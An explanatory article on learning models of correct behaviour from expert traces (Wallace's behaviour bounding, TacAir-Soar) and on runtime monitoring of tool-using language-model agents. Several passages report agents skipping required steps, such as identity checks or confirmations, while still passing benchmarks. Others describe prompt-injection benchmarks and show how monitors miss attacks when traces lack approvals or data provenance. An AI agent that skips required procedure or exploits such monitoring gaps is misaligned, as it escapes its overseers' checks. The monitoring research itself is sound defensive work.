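# Learning a model of correct behaviour from expert traces and checking an agent against it at runtime

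## Why correct behaviour is learned from an expert instead of written down

A software agent chooses its own actions to achieve a goal, such as flying a simulated aircraft or handling requests to an airline's service desk. Checking an agent requires a specification, which is a statement of what counts as correct behaviour, separate from the program that produces the behaviour. People can write a specification for some tasks, but for many others the only good one is implicit in how an expert does the task, so researchers have looked for ways to recover it from recordings of experts at work. *Behavior Bounding* (Wallace and Laird, 2003) presents one such method for comparing agents with the human experts they imitate.

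TacAir-Soar is a rule-based program that flies military aircraft in simulated exercises, standing in for human pilots when there are too few of them. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes a continuous 48-hour exercise in 1997 in which the program flew every American fixed-wing aircraft. The trainees in such exercises will later fly real missions in all-human teams, so a simulated wingman that wins by methods no human would use gives them the wrong practice. For this reason, *Behavior Bounding* (Wallace, 2009) requires an agent to reach the correct final state, such as enemy planes shot down, by a route that an expert would take. An expert may fly the same mission differently on different days, so there is no single route to copy.

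*Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* (Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison) describes a July 1998 exercise in which the program flew more than 200 sorties in five days, attacking airfields and air defences alongside pilots in manned simulators. In the first two days it shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. But the agents were so busy chasing enemy aircraft that they neglected their assigned missions, and the air defences they had failed to suppress would probably destroy the bombers behind them. The agents may not have been at fault, since they turned to fight when the escorts failed to keep the enemy off. By the end of the week, when the trainees had improved, the agents almost always reached their targets. Someone who knows how good pilots fly has to judge whether one in the same cockpit would have turned to fight or pressed on, because the numbers of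 kills and targets hit don't settle it.

### Errors in the specification and errors in the program

According to Wallace (2005), in *S-Assess*, nobody has completely codified what pilots know about correct behaviour in air combat, and pilots are not necessarily skilled at describing the reasoning behind what they do. Developers usually interview a pilot, asking them to break a mission down into goals, subgoals and single actions, and then turn the answers into rules. Wallace thinks interviews work tolerably well for the broad structure of a task (which subgoals serve which goal) but badly for the details, because both people have to work outside their expertise. The pilot has to explain the job instead of doing it, and the developer has to learn enough about air combat to decide which situations each remark applies to.

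An agent can therefore go wrong in two ways. A specification error is a mistake in the statement of what the agent should do, and an implementation error is a mistake in the program meant to carry it out. Suppose a pilot forgets to mention in the interview that one confirms a target's identity before firing. Even if the engineer turned the interview into flawless code, the agent would fire too soon. If the pilot did mention it but the engineer mistyped the condition, the agent would also fire too soon, but the code would need correcting instead of the specification. Both kinds of error are common. Large agents can take several person-years to build and run to many thousands of lines of code, so Wallace expects programming errors in the early versions of all but the most trivial agents, however good the specification is.

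Model checking, a family of methods that prove whether a program obeys a set of logical constraints, deals with implementation errors but takes the constraints as given. If the constraints contain the pilot's omission, the proof succeeds and the agent still fires too soon. Finding that error requires comparing the agent with the expert's actual behaviour, so Wallace offers this comparison as a complement to model checking.

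### Why testing before use is not enough

Testers usually make the comparison by running the agent through chosen scenarios while a domain expert and an engineer watch. Every test takes both people's time, and this is most wasteful near the end of development, when the major faults are gone and they watch for long stretches without finding anything. The bigger problem is coverage, because to show that an agent is free of errors, testers would have to examine every situation it could meet, and in most serious tasks the number of situations is enormous or infinite. Developers can treat similar situations as one, but even then they often lack the time and money to test enough of them.

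Testers also notice more faults when they can look more closely. After TacAir-Soar had flown in the 1997 exercise, Nielsen and colleagues put it into tight formation with manned simulators that had high-fidelity graphics. They saw jerky flight corrections and other faults that more casual observation could not detect. They also report that a pilot who had lost contact with the flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and flew with it for some distance before an exercise controller stepped in. The developers count this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a human. But this was a single incident in the confusion of simulated combat, and an aircraft can seem human-flown from a distance even when the program flying it makes poor decisions.

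Wallace concludes that validation has to continue once the agent is in use. This is done with a runtime check, which compares the agent's behaviour with a high-level description of correct behaviour during the task. A correctly built agent would not need this check, since its own preferences would lead it to the right choice. The check rests on the assumption that the agent's knowledge is inadequate, so the standard has to come from outside the agent's own rules and be able to overrule them, as it does in Wallace's S-Assess library.

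Ordinary testing makes this look feasible. Testers find errors only if they recognise them, so they must have some standard of correctness, even if nobody has written it down. Wallace infers that a program could apply the same standard once somebody has put it into a suitable form. Doing that is most of the difficulty, because an automatic check needs something like a list of everything that counts as a fault, and a pilot who can recognise a fault on sight may not be able to write that list in advance.

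### Where a specification can come from

A developer can write the specification by hand. A program can extract it from existing documents or induce it by generalising from observed behaviour.

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Revision of Production System Rule-Bases*, took the hand-written route with CLIPS-R, a system that repairs programs written in CLIPS, NASA's tool for building rule-based systems. The developer supplies a set of test cases, and Wallace writes each case as a triple $(S_i, C_{S_f}, C_E)$:

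- $S_i$ is the initial state of the world.
- $C_{S_f}$ is a set of constraints on the final state, that is, facts that must be true or false when the task is over. The car's tank must not be empty, for example.
- $C_E$ is a set of execution constraints, which apply along the way. They take the form of a finite-state machine, a diagram of permitted steps that fixes which observable action may follow which. One such constraint might require the agent to unlock a door before opening it.

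CLIPS-R runs the program on the cases and measures the share of constraints that the program violates. It then tries small repairs and keeps the one that lowers the average error most.

This works when good constraints are available. In a paper in Johnson Space Center's *Third Conference on CLIPS Proceedings* (1994), the same two researchers put random faults into a 15-rule program that diagnoses car trouble, then repaired it using 50 cases. The average error fell from 11.2% to 0.7% with one fault per program, and from 28.0% to 7.2% with three. A trial on a 93-rule program for identifying nematode worms shows that the repair depends heavily on the choice of cases. The researchers deleted one rule and damaged another. CLIPS-R found repairs that classified the cases correctly, but one rule no longer removed a fact that it should have, and a new rule recorded its answer under a different name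 than in the original program. None of the 50 cases exposed either difference, and the researchers concluded that such repair needs a comprehensive library of test cases.

Wallace has two objections to relying on such constraints for an agent like TacAir-Soar. First, execution constraints fine enough to catch subtle errors resemble the conditions in the agent's own rules and are about as hard to design and validate. The developer then has to validate the constraints as well as the agent, which Wallace calls a recursive validation problem. Coarser constraints avoid this problem but may miss real errors in a complex task. Second, a developer who can list every constraint needed to judge the agent could have programmed those constraints into the agent in the first place.

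The point about detail is the stronger of the two, because the other overlooks ordinary slips. A developer may know that unlocking comes before opening, build this into dozens of rules and get one of them wrong. A separate constraint can catch that mistake. Wallace faces the same question about his own learned model, and answers that a description not detailed enough to generate behaviour can still expose many errors in it. That answer also applies to a hand-written list. But the list cannot contain anything its author never knew or never thought to mention, and with expert pilots that is the main worry.

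Extracting rules from existing documents avoids relying on the developer's memory. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool for checking agents that run on large language models. Such an agent is given a system prompt, which is a standing set of written instructions, and tools, which are functions it can call, for example to cancel a booking. Each tool has a schema that specifies what inputs it accepts. AgentPex uses a language model to turn the prompt and schemas into checkable rules about the form of replies, the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls and permitted inputs. It then makes further language-model calls to score a finished record of the agent's work against those rules.

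In one airline case, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to find clashes and cancel the duplicates. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order and combination of steps. The agent cancelled the right two bookings and got full marks from the benchmark that supplied the case, which checks only the final state of the database and the agent's final communication. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. Four times the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. It had also told the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense", although the instructions rule out subjective comments, and it had never looked the bookings up again to confirm that they were cancelled.

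AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by 2026, earned full marks on the benchmark. Many of the violations were small. Across all of that model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were messages that combined text with a tool call. In a small manual check of ten extracted rules, nine were fully stated in the prompt and one had lost a condition.

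AgentPex is mostly limited to rules stated in the documents, though. Sharma and colleagues instruct the extracting model to take only concrete rules that the source states directly, and to return an empty set when it finds no explicit rule of a given type. This sensibly guards against invented rules, but it leaves unwritten rules unchecked. The exception is a plan that a language model predicts for the particular request from the task, the prompt and the tools. The confirmation step that was missing in the airline case came from such a plan. That step may well be good practice, but no expert in airline service supplied it.

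TacAir-Soar's developers drew on the many documents available to pilots. Nielsen and colleagues describe links from the program's rules to doctrine, supporting documents and interviews with experts. An episode from a later demonstration suggests that an agent can follow written procedure correctly and still not behave like an expert. A TacAir-Soar wingman had moved out of sight of its leader, a human pilot, who told it to turn to heading 270. The agent held its course and asked the leader to authenticate, because theatre procedures require a pilot to verify unknown directives with a code. Once it had the code, it turned and rejoined. The developers commented that they now knew they had a "novice pilot" for a wingman.

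The case for induction is that the difference between a novice and an expert does show in how experts fly. The expert performs the task, which is what experts are good at, and a program generalises from the recordings. The result can also correct the interviews, since Wallace notes that the method can reveal where an expert's explanation departs from what the expert does. The expert must still say which goals lay behind the actions, because an observer cannot see them. Induction also avoids the recursive validation problem only if the learned description stays much simpler than the agent, so that a person can read it and spot its mistakes.

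### From recording to response

The method has four steps: record, generalise, compare and respond. Recording produces behaviour traces, which list in time order the situation, the actor's current goals and the action taken at each step. When the actor is a person, the goals come from goal annotations, notes that the person adds during the task or just after it to say which goal an action served. A learning program then generalises the expert's traces into a constraint model, a compact description of permitted behaviour that is used to judge an agent but need not be able to do the task (Wallace and Laird's version, the hierarchical behaviour representation, is a tree of goals and actions). If the expert destroys the enemy's lead aircraft before its wingman in every trace, the model will require that order, but a single trace with the order reversed will remove the requirement. The agent's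 behaviour can be compared with the model afterwards, using recorded traces, or at runtime, one decision at a time. The comparison can produce false alarms, where it flags correct behaviour, and missed errors, where it accepts incorrect behaviour. In response to mismatches found after a test, a developer can repair the program. A runtime check can block an action before the agent takes it and, if the agent proposes no acceptable alternative, pass the decision to a human.

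## What an expert trace records

A behaviour trace samples an actor at successive moments and notes the same three things each time. Wallace writes it as

$$B = \big((s, G, a)_0,\ (s, G, a)_1,\ \ldots,\ (s, G, a)_n\big)$$

At the $i$th sampling point, $s$ is the state of the environment, $G$ is the set of goals the actor is pursuing and $a$ is the action the actor is performing. $G$ is a set because an actor can pursue a goal and the larger goal it serves at the same time. For example, a pilot heading for a waypoint is also flying the mission that includes it.

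Wallace illustrates this with a flight task. Leaving out the states, the trace runs roughly as follows, with lower-level goals indented:

```
Goal    Fly-Mission           altitude 30000; patrol-speed 800
  Goal    Achieve-Waypoint    waypoint AZ-12; threat-level low; ETA 10 min
    Action  set-altitude      30000
    Action  compute-heading   AZ-12
    Action  set-heading
  Goal    Return-to-Base
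    ...
```

The values on the right are parameters, such as the waypoint or altitude. When the pilot computes the heading, the triple consists of the state at that moment, the goals {Fly-Mission, Achieve-Waypoint} and the action compute-heading with the parameter AZ-12.

The choice of what goes into $s$ limits what a program can learn. *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* (van Lent and Laird) describes Observo-Soar, a program that watches an expert and writes rules so that it can do the task itself. An engineer first lists the features that describe a situation, keeping as close as possible to the expert's own concepts. In a simulated patrol flight, the list included features for having reached the take-off heading, altitude and speed, and from these Observo-Soar learned exactly when take-off ends. The pilot also began a new leg of the patrol when the plane came within 3,000 metres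 of a set position. The trace held the current range (2,987 metres) and the 3,000-metre threshold as separate features, but had no feature for whether the range had dropped below the threshold. Observo-Soar never learned that the two were connected, and instead added each new range to a list of alternatives.

### Why the actor has to state the goals

An observer can record states and actions but cannot see goals, and the same action can serve different goals. For example, a pilot may set a new heading to reach a waypoint or to go home. The pilot's goal determines which headings are acceptable and which steps should come first.

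In an early experiment in copying pilots, described by van Lent and Laird, Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie (1992) had a person fly a simulated Cessna along a fixed route 30 times, logging the sensor readings and control positions about 20 times a second. The researchers then tried to learn a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the readings, to set each control. Learning from the whole log failed, so they cut the flight into seven stages, such as taking off and climbing to 2,000 feet, and learned a separate tree for each of the four controls in each stage. With the resulting 28 trees, the simulated plane took off, followed the route and landed. The researchers also changed the data in other ways, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of goals, but van Lent and Laird count the lack of goal knowledge as a major reason the first attempt failed.

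The stages worked as goal annotations only because everyone knew the route beforehand. In most tasks the goals are less predictable. Wallace assumes they arise from the actor's own aims and the situations that come up, and that they change during the task. For example, an observer can't tell from an order to patrol an area when the pilot stopped heading for a waypoint and started chasing an intruder.

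Goals also matter to the runtime check. In *S-Assess*, Wallace points out that a monitor watching only outward actions can miss errors in the agent's reasoning and choice of goals. An agent that has wrongly decided to return to base may fly for a while just as it would toward a waypoint.

### How the annotations are collected

Traces are easy to collect from a program, because it can write its current goals and the state to a file as it works. A human expert can name the goals aloud during the task or immediately afterwards. Wallace takes this procedure from *Learning Hierarchical Performance Knowledge by Observation* (van Lent and Laird, 1999). It is part of their work on KnoMic ("Knowledge Mimic"), the successor to Observo-Soar. KnoMic turns annotated traces into rules that an agent can use to perform the task. In a talk abstract that Klavins (2000) circulated as *AI Seminar*, van Lent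 reports results in tactical air combat and says that KnoMic detects many types of error in what it has learned and can correct some of them by returning to the expert for instruction.

Könik and Laird (2002), in *Hierarchical Procedural Knowledge Learning Through Observation using Inductive Logic Programming*, ask the expert for more precise annotations. They thought KnoMic would have difficulty with several objects of the same kind, such as a group of enemies, because it described each situation as a plain list of features and values. The expert plays Quake, a first-person shooting game, through an interface that records the trace, then marks intervals of it with the name of the subtask and the objects involved, such as getting a particular item or going to a particular door. The expert picks the item or door from a map on the screen. This ensures that the annotation refers to the same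 object as the trace, which a spoken remark about "that door" would not.

The learning program uses the endpoints of these intervals to learn when a subtask should start and stop. States just before the expert began the subtask are examples of when to start it. States where the expert chose a different subtask while pursuing the same higher-level goal are counterexamples. To learn when to stop, the program compares the point where the expert finished with the period when the expert was still carrying out the subtask. An annotation that starts a few seconds late can therefore mislabel a state. When Könik and Laird published this design, they had tested it only on randomly generated examples in a simplified model of the game and had not yet begun experiments with real expert traces. They later developed the approach in *Learning Goal Hierarchies from Structured Observations and Expert Annotations*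 (2006).

Timing was already a difficulty for Observo-Soar, which assumes that whatever changed last before a switch of goals caused the switch. On the patrol flight, this gave reasonable versions of eight of the nine rules it learned. The ninth, for starting take-off, picked up many needless conditions because nearly everything had just changed when the simulator started. But the "expert" in this trial was a small version of TacAir-Soar, which could declare each goal the moment it adopted it. Human experts react to a cue after a delay that differs from one expert to another, and sometimes they anticipate the cue and act before it. Van Lent and Laird left the problem of human timing for later work.

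### What recording costs and what it leaves out

An expert supplies states and actions just by performing the task, and van Lent and Laird say that learning by observation requires nothing more of experts. But Observo-Soar also needs the expert to declare goals and subgoals, and Könik and Laird need every interval marked and its objects identified. Experts who explain this while flying have less attention for the flight, and if they annotate afterwards they have to rely on memory.

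A more awkward objection is that a goal annotation is an explanation, and experts were recorded because they are often poor at explaining what they do. Wallace's view that experts describe the structure of a task better than its details offers an answer, since the expert annotates only the structure and the recording supplies the details. This is plausible, but Wallace's experiments don't test it, because they used a software agent in place of the expert. Wallace did this partly to keep the results free of the complications of getting knowledge out of people, and partly to compare the two agents' rules directly. The goals in those traces came from a program's log, so the experiments don't show how accurate a pilot's spoken goals would be.

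The trace also omits how the actor reached each decision. An agent may simulate several moves ahead, or weigh the expected benefit of climbing against that of turning, but the trace records only the goal or action it finally chooses. Wallace accepts this loss because a pilot cannot write out such reasoning in full, and the method needs traces of the same form from people and programs. As a result, an agent that does the right thing for a bad reason will look correct until that reason leads it to do the wrong thing.

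Wallace also assumes that the actor chooses from a fixed body of knowledge and does not learn during the recording. The trainees in the 1998 air exercise would have broken this assumption, because they improved noticeably within a week. A program generalising from all their flights would have treated the mistakes of the first two days as correct behaviour, along with the better flying that followed.

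Mixing several experts raises a similar problem. Van Lent and Laird see recordings of different people as a way to capture a range of acceptable styles. Sammut and colleagues kept their pilots' logs apart because the pilots achieved the same goals by different techniques. A mixture of techniques may be useless for learning to fly, but it is more useful for a checker, which only has to recognise each technique as acceptable. The checker may then also accept combinations that no single pilot would fly.

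Even one expert's trace contains noise. The Cessna pilot constantly made small corrections, and the learned trees flew more smoothly than the pilot. A model that treated every correction as a required step would raise false alarms about an agent that flew better.

### Traces of language-model agents

The raw record of a language-model agent is a transcript of messages, tool calls and results. Before a program can check it against rules, someone has to turn it into typed events, entries that each belong to one of a fixed set of kinds. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, define an event as

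$$e = \langle \tau, \alpha, \kappa, \iota, \bar{a}, \lambda \rangle$$

Here $\tau$ is the time, $\alpha$ the actor, $\kappa$ the kind of event (a tool call, a tool result, an observation or a user's message), $\iota$ the tool, $\bar{a}$ its arguments and $\lambda$ a set of labels describing the content.

They also require the recorder to sit between the agent and its tools, so that the log stays accurate even if someone has manipulated the agent. The recorder must give the same timestamp to everything that one tool call makes true. A single call might open a channel and change a file's location, and if the recorder gave these different timestamps, a rule about what may happen within a given period would give wrong results without any visible error.

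This event has fields for the action and for observations of the state but, unlike Wallace's triple, none for goals. The user's message gives the task, but not the subgoal the agent was pursuing when it made a particular call.

The designer must also decide how finely to divide events into kinds. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses five kinds of risky action: destroying data, disabling protections, committing money, sending information out, and changing settings or operating devices. One of the paper's recorded runs consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation of a deletion and the deletion itself. The paper's program reduces these four calls to two events, an approval followed by a destructive action. These two events are enough to check that approval came first, but they don't record what the agent deleted.

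They sort tools by looking for words such as "delete" in their names. This matched their own hand classification exactly for 47 of 54 tool names. An early version mistook unrelated tools from the messaging service Slack for approvals because their names contained the letters "ack". Researchers who learn finite-state models from transcripts must make a similar choice when they group messages and calls into activities.

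### How much the record limits the check

The same paper tests how far existing recordings support this kind of checking. The researchers replayed stored runs from three collections without running any agent. AgentDojo contains attacks in which someone plants an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 attacks, each built from harmless-looking tool calls that lead up to a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, but most of its unsafe cases are harmful in their content, such as misinformation or bad advice, which rules about kinds of action cannot judge. The researchers checked the runs with MonPoly, an existing program for testing logs against rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language that can express what must have happened earlier, to which object and how long ago. They wrote one rule for each kind of risky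 action. For destructive actions it reads

$$\Box\, \forall a.\ \big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(a)\big)$$

or, in words, whenever the agent takes a destructive action, an approval must already have occurred.

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) in AgentDojo's runs of GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. They also flagged 36 of 123 runs with no attack (29.3%). On STAC, they flagged the final harmful action in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). In the other 136, the final action, such as changing a calendar, belonged to none of the five kinds of action. Three other monitors flagged the same 347 chains, so a better monitor using the same rules and events wouldn't have caught more.

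The problem was that the recordings contained very little for the rules to use:

| Recorded in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval, as a tool call | 0% of runs | 1.2% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Real times | none | none |
| Structured record of the state | none | none |

AgentDojo has no approvals, so each rule flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues note that a simple list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. The rules also raised many flags on ordinary runs, because the agent's job includes risky actions such as paying bills and sending email.

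The checks improved where the recordings contained useful history. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to an account that appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it goes to one that appears only in the text of an email. Both runs make the same three calls, so a program can distinguish them only if the trace records the arguments, the results and where the account number came from. When the researchers changed the payment rule to flag only payees missing from earlier account records, the share of ordinary banking runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of successful attacks detected fell from 79.2% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 ordinary runs. Across 700 such runs from many models, the change removed 75 flags. A record of where data came from is useful only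 if an attacker cannot forge it, and a simple version of this check was easy to fool.

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so better logging alone would not have supplied the approvals. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service in which the agent must get the customer's agreement before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave permission before the change. These approvals were in the customers' messages, and a search of tool names found none of them, so a trace built from tool calls alone would have missed them. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the approvals improved detection.

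The study concludes that the value of this kind of monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. It proposes twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before, the state after, and how far the data's origin can be trusted. The study used hand-written rules and recorded runs, so it shows what a monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would behave once blocked. Missing records would limit a learned model at least as much as hand-written rules, because a model can't learn that approval must come before deletion if the traces never record approvals.

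### Expert traces and an agent's own runs

An agent's own runs have the same format as an expert's and are much easier to collect, but we have reason to treat the behaviour in the expert's runs as correct. The expert doesn't have to be human. In Wallace's experiments, a program served as the expert because its behaviour was, by definition, what the other agents were supposed to reproduce.

Two deliberately flawed agents from those experiments show what happens without such a standard. The expert program could do its task, finding an object in a simulated world, in four ways. One flawed agent had an extra rule and could do the task in twelve ways, four of which matched the expert's. The other lacked a rule and could do it in eight ways, four of which also matched. Both still found the object. A model that covered everything the first agent normally did would accept all twelve ways, including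 the eight the expert never used, and so would treat the agent's fault as normal.

Usual behaviour can still be a reasonable standard in some settings. Wallace notes that people in computer security typically assume a group of programs works correctly unless an outsider subverts it. Under that assumption, a departure from past behaviour is a sign of trouble. For the runtime check, Wallace assumes instead that the agent itself is at fault, so its past behaviour cannot serve as the standard.

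The ordinary runs in AgentDojo have this weakness even though nobody attacked the agent in them. They contain no approvals, so a model learned from them would treat acting without approval as normal. It might flag a payment to an unfamiliar account, but it would have no basis for flagging a payment because it was unapproved. To learn correct behaviour from such runs, a program needs a judgement from outside them, such as a person's label marking each run as safe or unsafe.

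## What the constraint model contains and why it can be learned

Before a program can generalise from an expert's traces, someone has to decide what kind of description it should produce. In *S-Assess*, Wallace sets three requirements for the constraint model:

- **Simplicity:** people must find the model easier to understand than the agent's own rules, to avoid the recursive validation problem.
- **Constructibility:** a program must be able to build the model from observations of the expert, so that the expert never has to put the specification into words.
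- **Efficacy:** the model must still expose the errors that matter.

These requirements conflict because the easiest way to meet the first two is to leave things out of the model, but a model with less in it can detect fewer kinds of error.

Constructibility means that the model may contain only what an annotated trace supplies: the goals and actions, their order, their parameters and the state at each step. If a pilot always confirms a target's identity before firing, the traces show both actions in that order, so a program can learn the rule. It can't learn how the pilot weighed one heading against another, because traces don't record such reasoning.

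Since traces include the state of the environment, constructibility would also allow rules that depend on it, such as a rule to climb before turning when there is cloud. Wallace's model omits these conditions and keeps only features that are parameters of a particular goal or action, such as the altitude in a decision to climb. This makes the model smaller, but it also means that the model misses some errors.

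### Why a list of states is not enough

Some earlier systems judged an agent by the states it or its environment entered. Wallace mentions one that defined what was allowed in logical sentences and another that used explicit information about failure states. Judging by states works well when failure is itself a state, such as an aircraft flying too low. Wallace considers it insufficient for agents like TacAir-Soar, which are better described by the sequence of goals they pursue and actions they take.

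Order also matters in more ordinary work. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail service agent that must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a digital camera. The agent looked up her order and disclosed its details without confirming who she was, even though it was running with DynaGuard, a second language model that judges an agent's output against written policies. If the agent had confirmed her identity afterwards, the final state would have been the same as in a correct run, with her identity confirmed and the details disclosed.

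A designer can turn this rule into one about states by recording in the state whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. The rule then forbids any state in which the agent has disclosed details and the identity is still unconfirmed. But the designer has to know the rule already. When an expert's practice is unwritten, nobody knows in advance which facts about the past will matter, so the designer would have to record one for every pair of steps whose order might be important. Wallace's model stores those pairs directly.

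### The hierarchical behaviour representation

The hierarchical behaviour representation is a tree. Its leaves are single actions and its other nodes are goals. The children of a goal are the subgoals and actions that the expert has used to achieve it. After one trace of the flight to waypoint AZ-12, the part of the tree for that goal looks roughly like this:

```
Achieve-Waypoint      waypoint {AZ-12}; threat-level {low}; ETA 10 min
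  set-altitude        Always    30000
  compute-heading     Always    {AZ-12}
  set-heading         Always
  Order: set-altitude, then compute-heading, then set-heading
```

An ordering constraint requires one child of a goal to come before another. The labels "Always" and "Sometimes" show whether a child was present every time the expert achieved the goal or only some of the time. The model also limits numeric parameters to the range between the lowest and highest values seen, and symbolic parameters to the set of values seen. If the pilot later sets the altitude to 20000, the permitted range becomes 20000 to 30000, which includes many altitudes the pilot never chose.

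An action that serves two goals gets a separate node under each, because its parameters and its place in the order may differ. Within one goal, all occurrences of an action share one node. The model therefore cannot record that an expert does A, then B, then A again, and this caused one of its failures in testing. It also assumes that the actor pursues only one line of goals at any moment, from the overall mission down to the current step. A pilot who tracks an intruder while flying to a waypoint has two goals at the same level, which the tree cannot directly represent.

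Ordering constraints apply only between children of the same goal, so the model can require all of one goal to come before another, but it cannot link a step inside one to a step inside the other. In the retail case, it could require "identify the customer" to come before "handle the return". The rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for this policy also requires that the order belong to the customer the agent has identified. Wallace's model cannot express this, because the requirement relates two parameters and the model stores the permitted values of each parameter separately.

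Wallace suggests that, besides being used for direct comparison, the tree could supply the logical constraints that model checking needs when an expert cannot state them.

### From And/Or to Always/Sometimes

In the original version of the model, the labels belonged to the goals. An And goal needed all of its children every time, and an Or goal did not. (Despite the name, the expert could use several children of an Or goal on the same occasion, and any ordering constraints between them still applied.)

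Suppose in a second trace the pilot reaches the waypoint using set-heading alone, perhaps because the altitude was already right. Achieve-Waypoint then changes from And to Or, and the model no longer requires any particular child. An agent that set its altitude and computed a heading but never turned would pass the check.

In *S-Assess*, Wallace moved the labels to the children. After the same two traces, set-altitude and compute-heading are Sometimes nodes, but set-heading is still an Always node, so the model detects the missing turn. The new labels can express everything the old ones could, since an And goal is one whose children are all Always nodes. In 2009 Wallace reported that the change makes the model no harder to learn. Preliminary results on data from an environment built on the video game Unreal showed a minor improvement, but Wallace had not tested the change in detail.

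### What the model saves by treating goals as independent

The tree records the expert's methods for each goal separately, so it can be learned from fewer observations than a model that stores whole runs. Wallace gives the example of a task with two goals, each of which the expert can achieve in four ways. A model that stored whole runs would need sixteen observations, one for each pair of methods, while the tree needs only four, such as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), because these show every method for each goal. With five such goals, the model of whole runs would need 1,024 observations and the tree would still need four.

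Four runs is the best case, since an expert will usually repeat some methods before showing them all. If the expert chose each method at random with equal probability, it would take about 10 runs on average to show all four methods for both goals, still far fewer than the roughly 54 needed to show all sixteen pairs.

The drawback is that the model accepts the other twelve pairs without evidence that they are correct. Suppose a pilot always leaves a target at the same level as the approach, whether low or high. If the approach and the exit are separate goals, the model will also accept a low approach followed by a high exit, which an expert might avoid.

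### How many traces the model needs

The number of traces needed depends on how many models the learning program must choose between. Wallace takes the bound on this number from a standard result in learning theory by David Haussler. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for programs that check step-by-step reasoning, and its short proof also applies here.

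Let $|H|$ be the number of possible models, $\varepsilon$ the largest error rate we will tolerate, and $\delta$ the chance we will accept that an unlucky sample leads to a model whose error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$.

1. Call a model bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of runs. The chance that a bad model judges one randomly drawn trace correctly is less than $1-\varepsilon$. For $m$ independent traces, the chance that it judges them all correctly is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
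2. There are at most $|H|$ bad models, so the chance that any of them fits all the traces is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. Setting this to be no more than $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The remaining step is to count the models. In a tree with $N$ nodes, each node has one of two types, which gives $2^N$ combinations. For each node, Wallace also allows a list of $N$ yes-or-no entries that say which other nodes must come after it. That gives another $2^{N^2}$ combinations, so $|H|$ is at most $2^{N^2+N}$, and

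$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left((N^2+N)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With four nodes, the first term in the brackets is 13.86 and the second is 3.00, so 169 traces are enough. With 32 nodes, the size of the tree in Wallace's first test domain, about 7,350 traces are enough. Halving the error rate $\varepsilon$ doubles this number, but reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 40 traces.

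The number of traces needed to learn the model grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the time needed to process each trace is also polynomial in the number of nodes. The model therefore meets the usual theoretical standard for efficient learning, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability.

Nobody is likely to record 7,350 annotated flights by an expert pilot, but the formula is a loose worst case. It allows an ordering constraint between every pair of nodes, although only children of the same goal can have one. If no goal has more than three children, three yes-or-no entries per node are enough to cover both the types and the orders, and the numbers fall sharply:

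| Nodes in the tree | Traces by Wallace's formula | Traces if no goal has more than three children |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 | 93 |
| 32 (first test domain) | 7,350 | 675 |
| 44 (second test domain) | 13,755 | 925 |

The formula also has to cover every expert the model could describe, however irregular, but real experts can be much more regular. In Wallace's object-finding task, for example, four traces cover everything the expert program could do.

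The count is too low in other respects, because it assumes the shape of the tree is known and ignores parameters. A parameter that can take any of 50 waypoint names adds 50 yes-or-no entries, which require about 350 more traces at the same error rate. Numerical ranges need a different argument, because there are infinitely many of them.

The bound also depends on assumptions that recordings may not meet. The traces must be independent and come from the same mix of situations that the agent will face. Ten flights by one pilot in one week of clear weather are not independent, and they provide little information about storms. The model must also be able to represent the expert's true standard, and every trace must be correct.

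### What expert traces alone can guarantee

When all the traces come from an expert, this bound $\varepsilon$ limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed errors. It applies only to runs like those in the sample, all of which are correct. A model that accepted everything would fit the sample perfectly and never be wrong about another expert run, though it would catch no errors. As Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) write in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, positive examples "give no information about the negative region".

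The tightest model that fits the traces keeps every constraint that no trace has broken. Choosing it prevents missed errors, provided the model can express the expert's true standard. That standard is then one of the models that fit the traces. The tightest model accepts only what every fitting model accepts, so it rejects everything the true standard forbids, though it can also raise false alarms.

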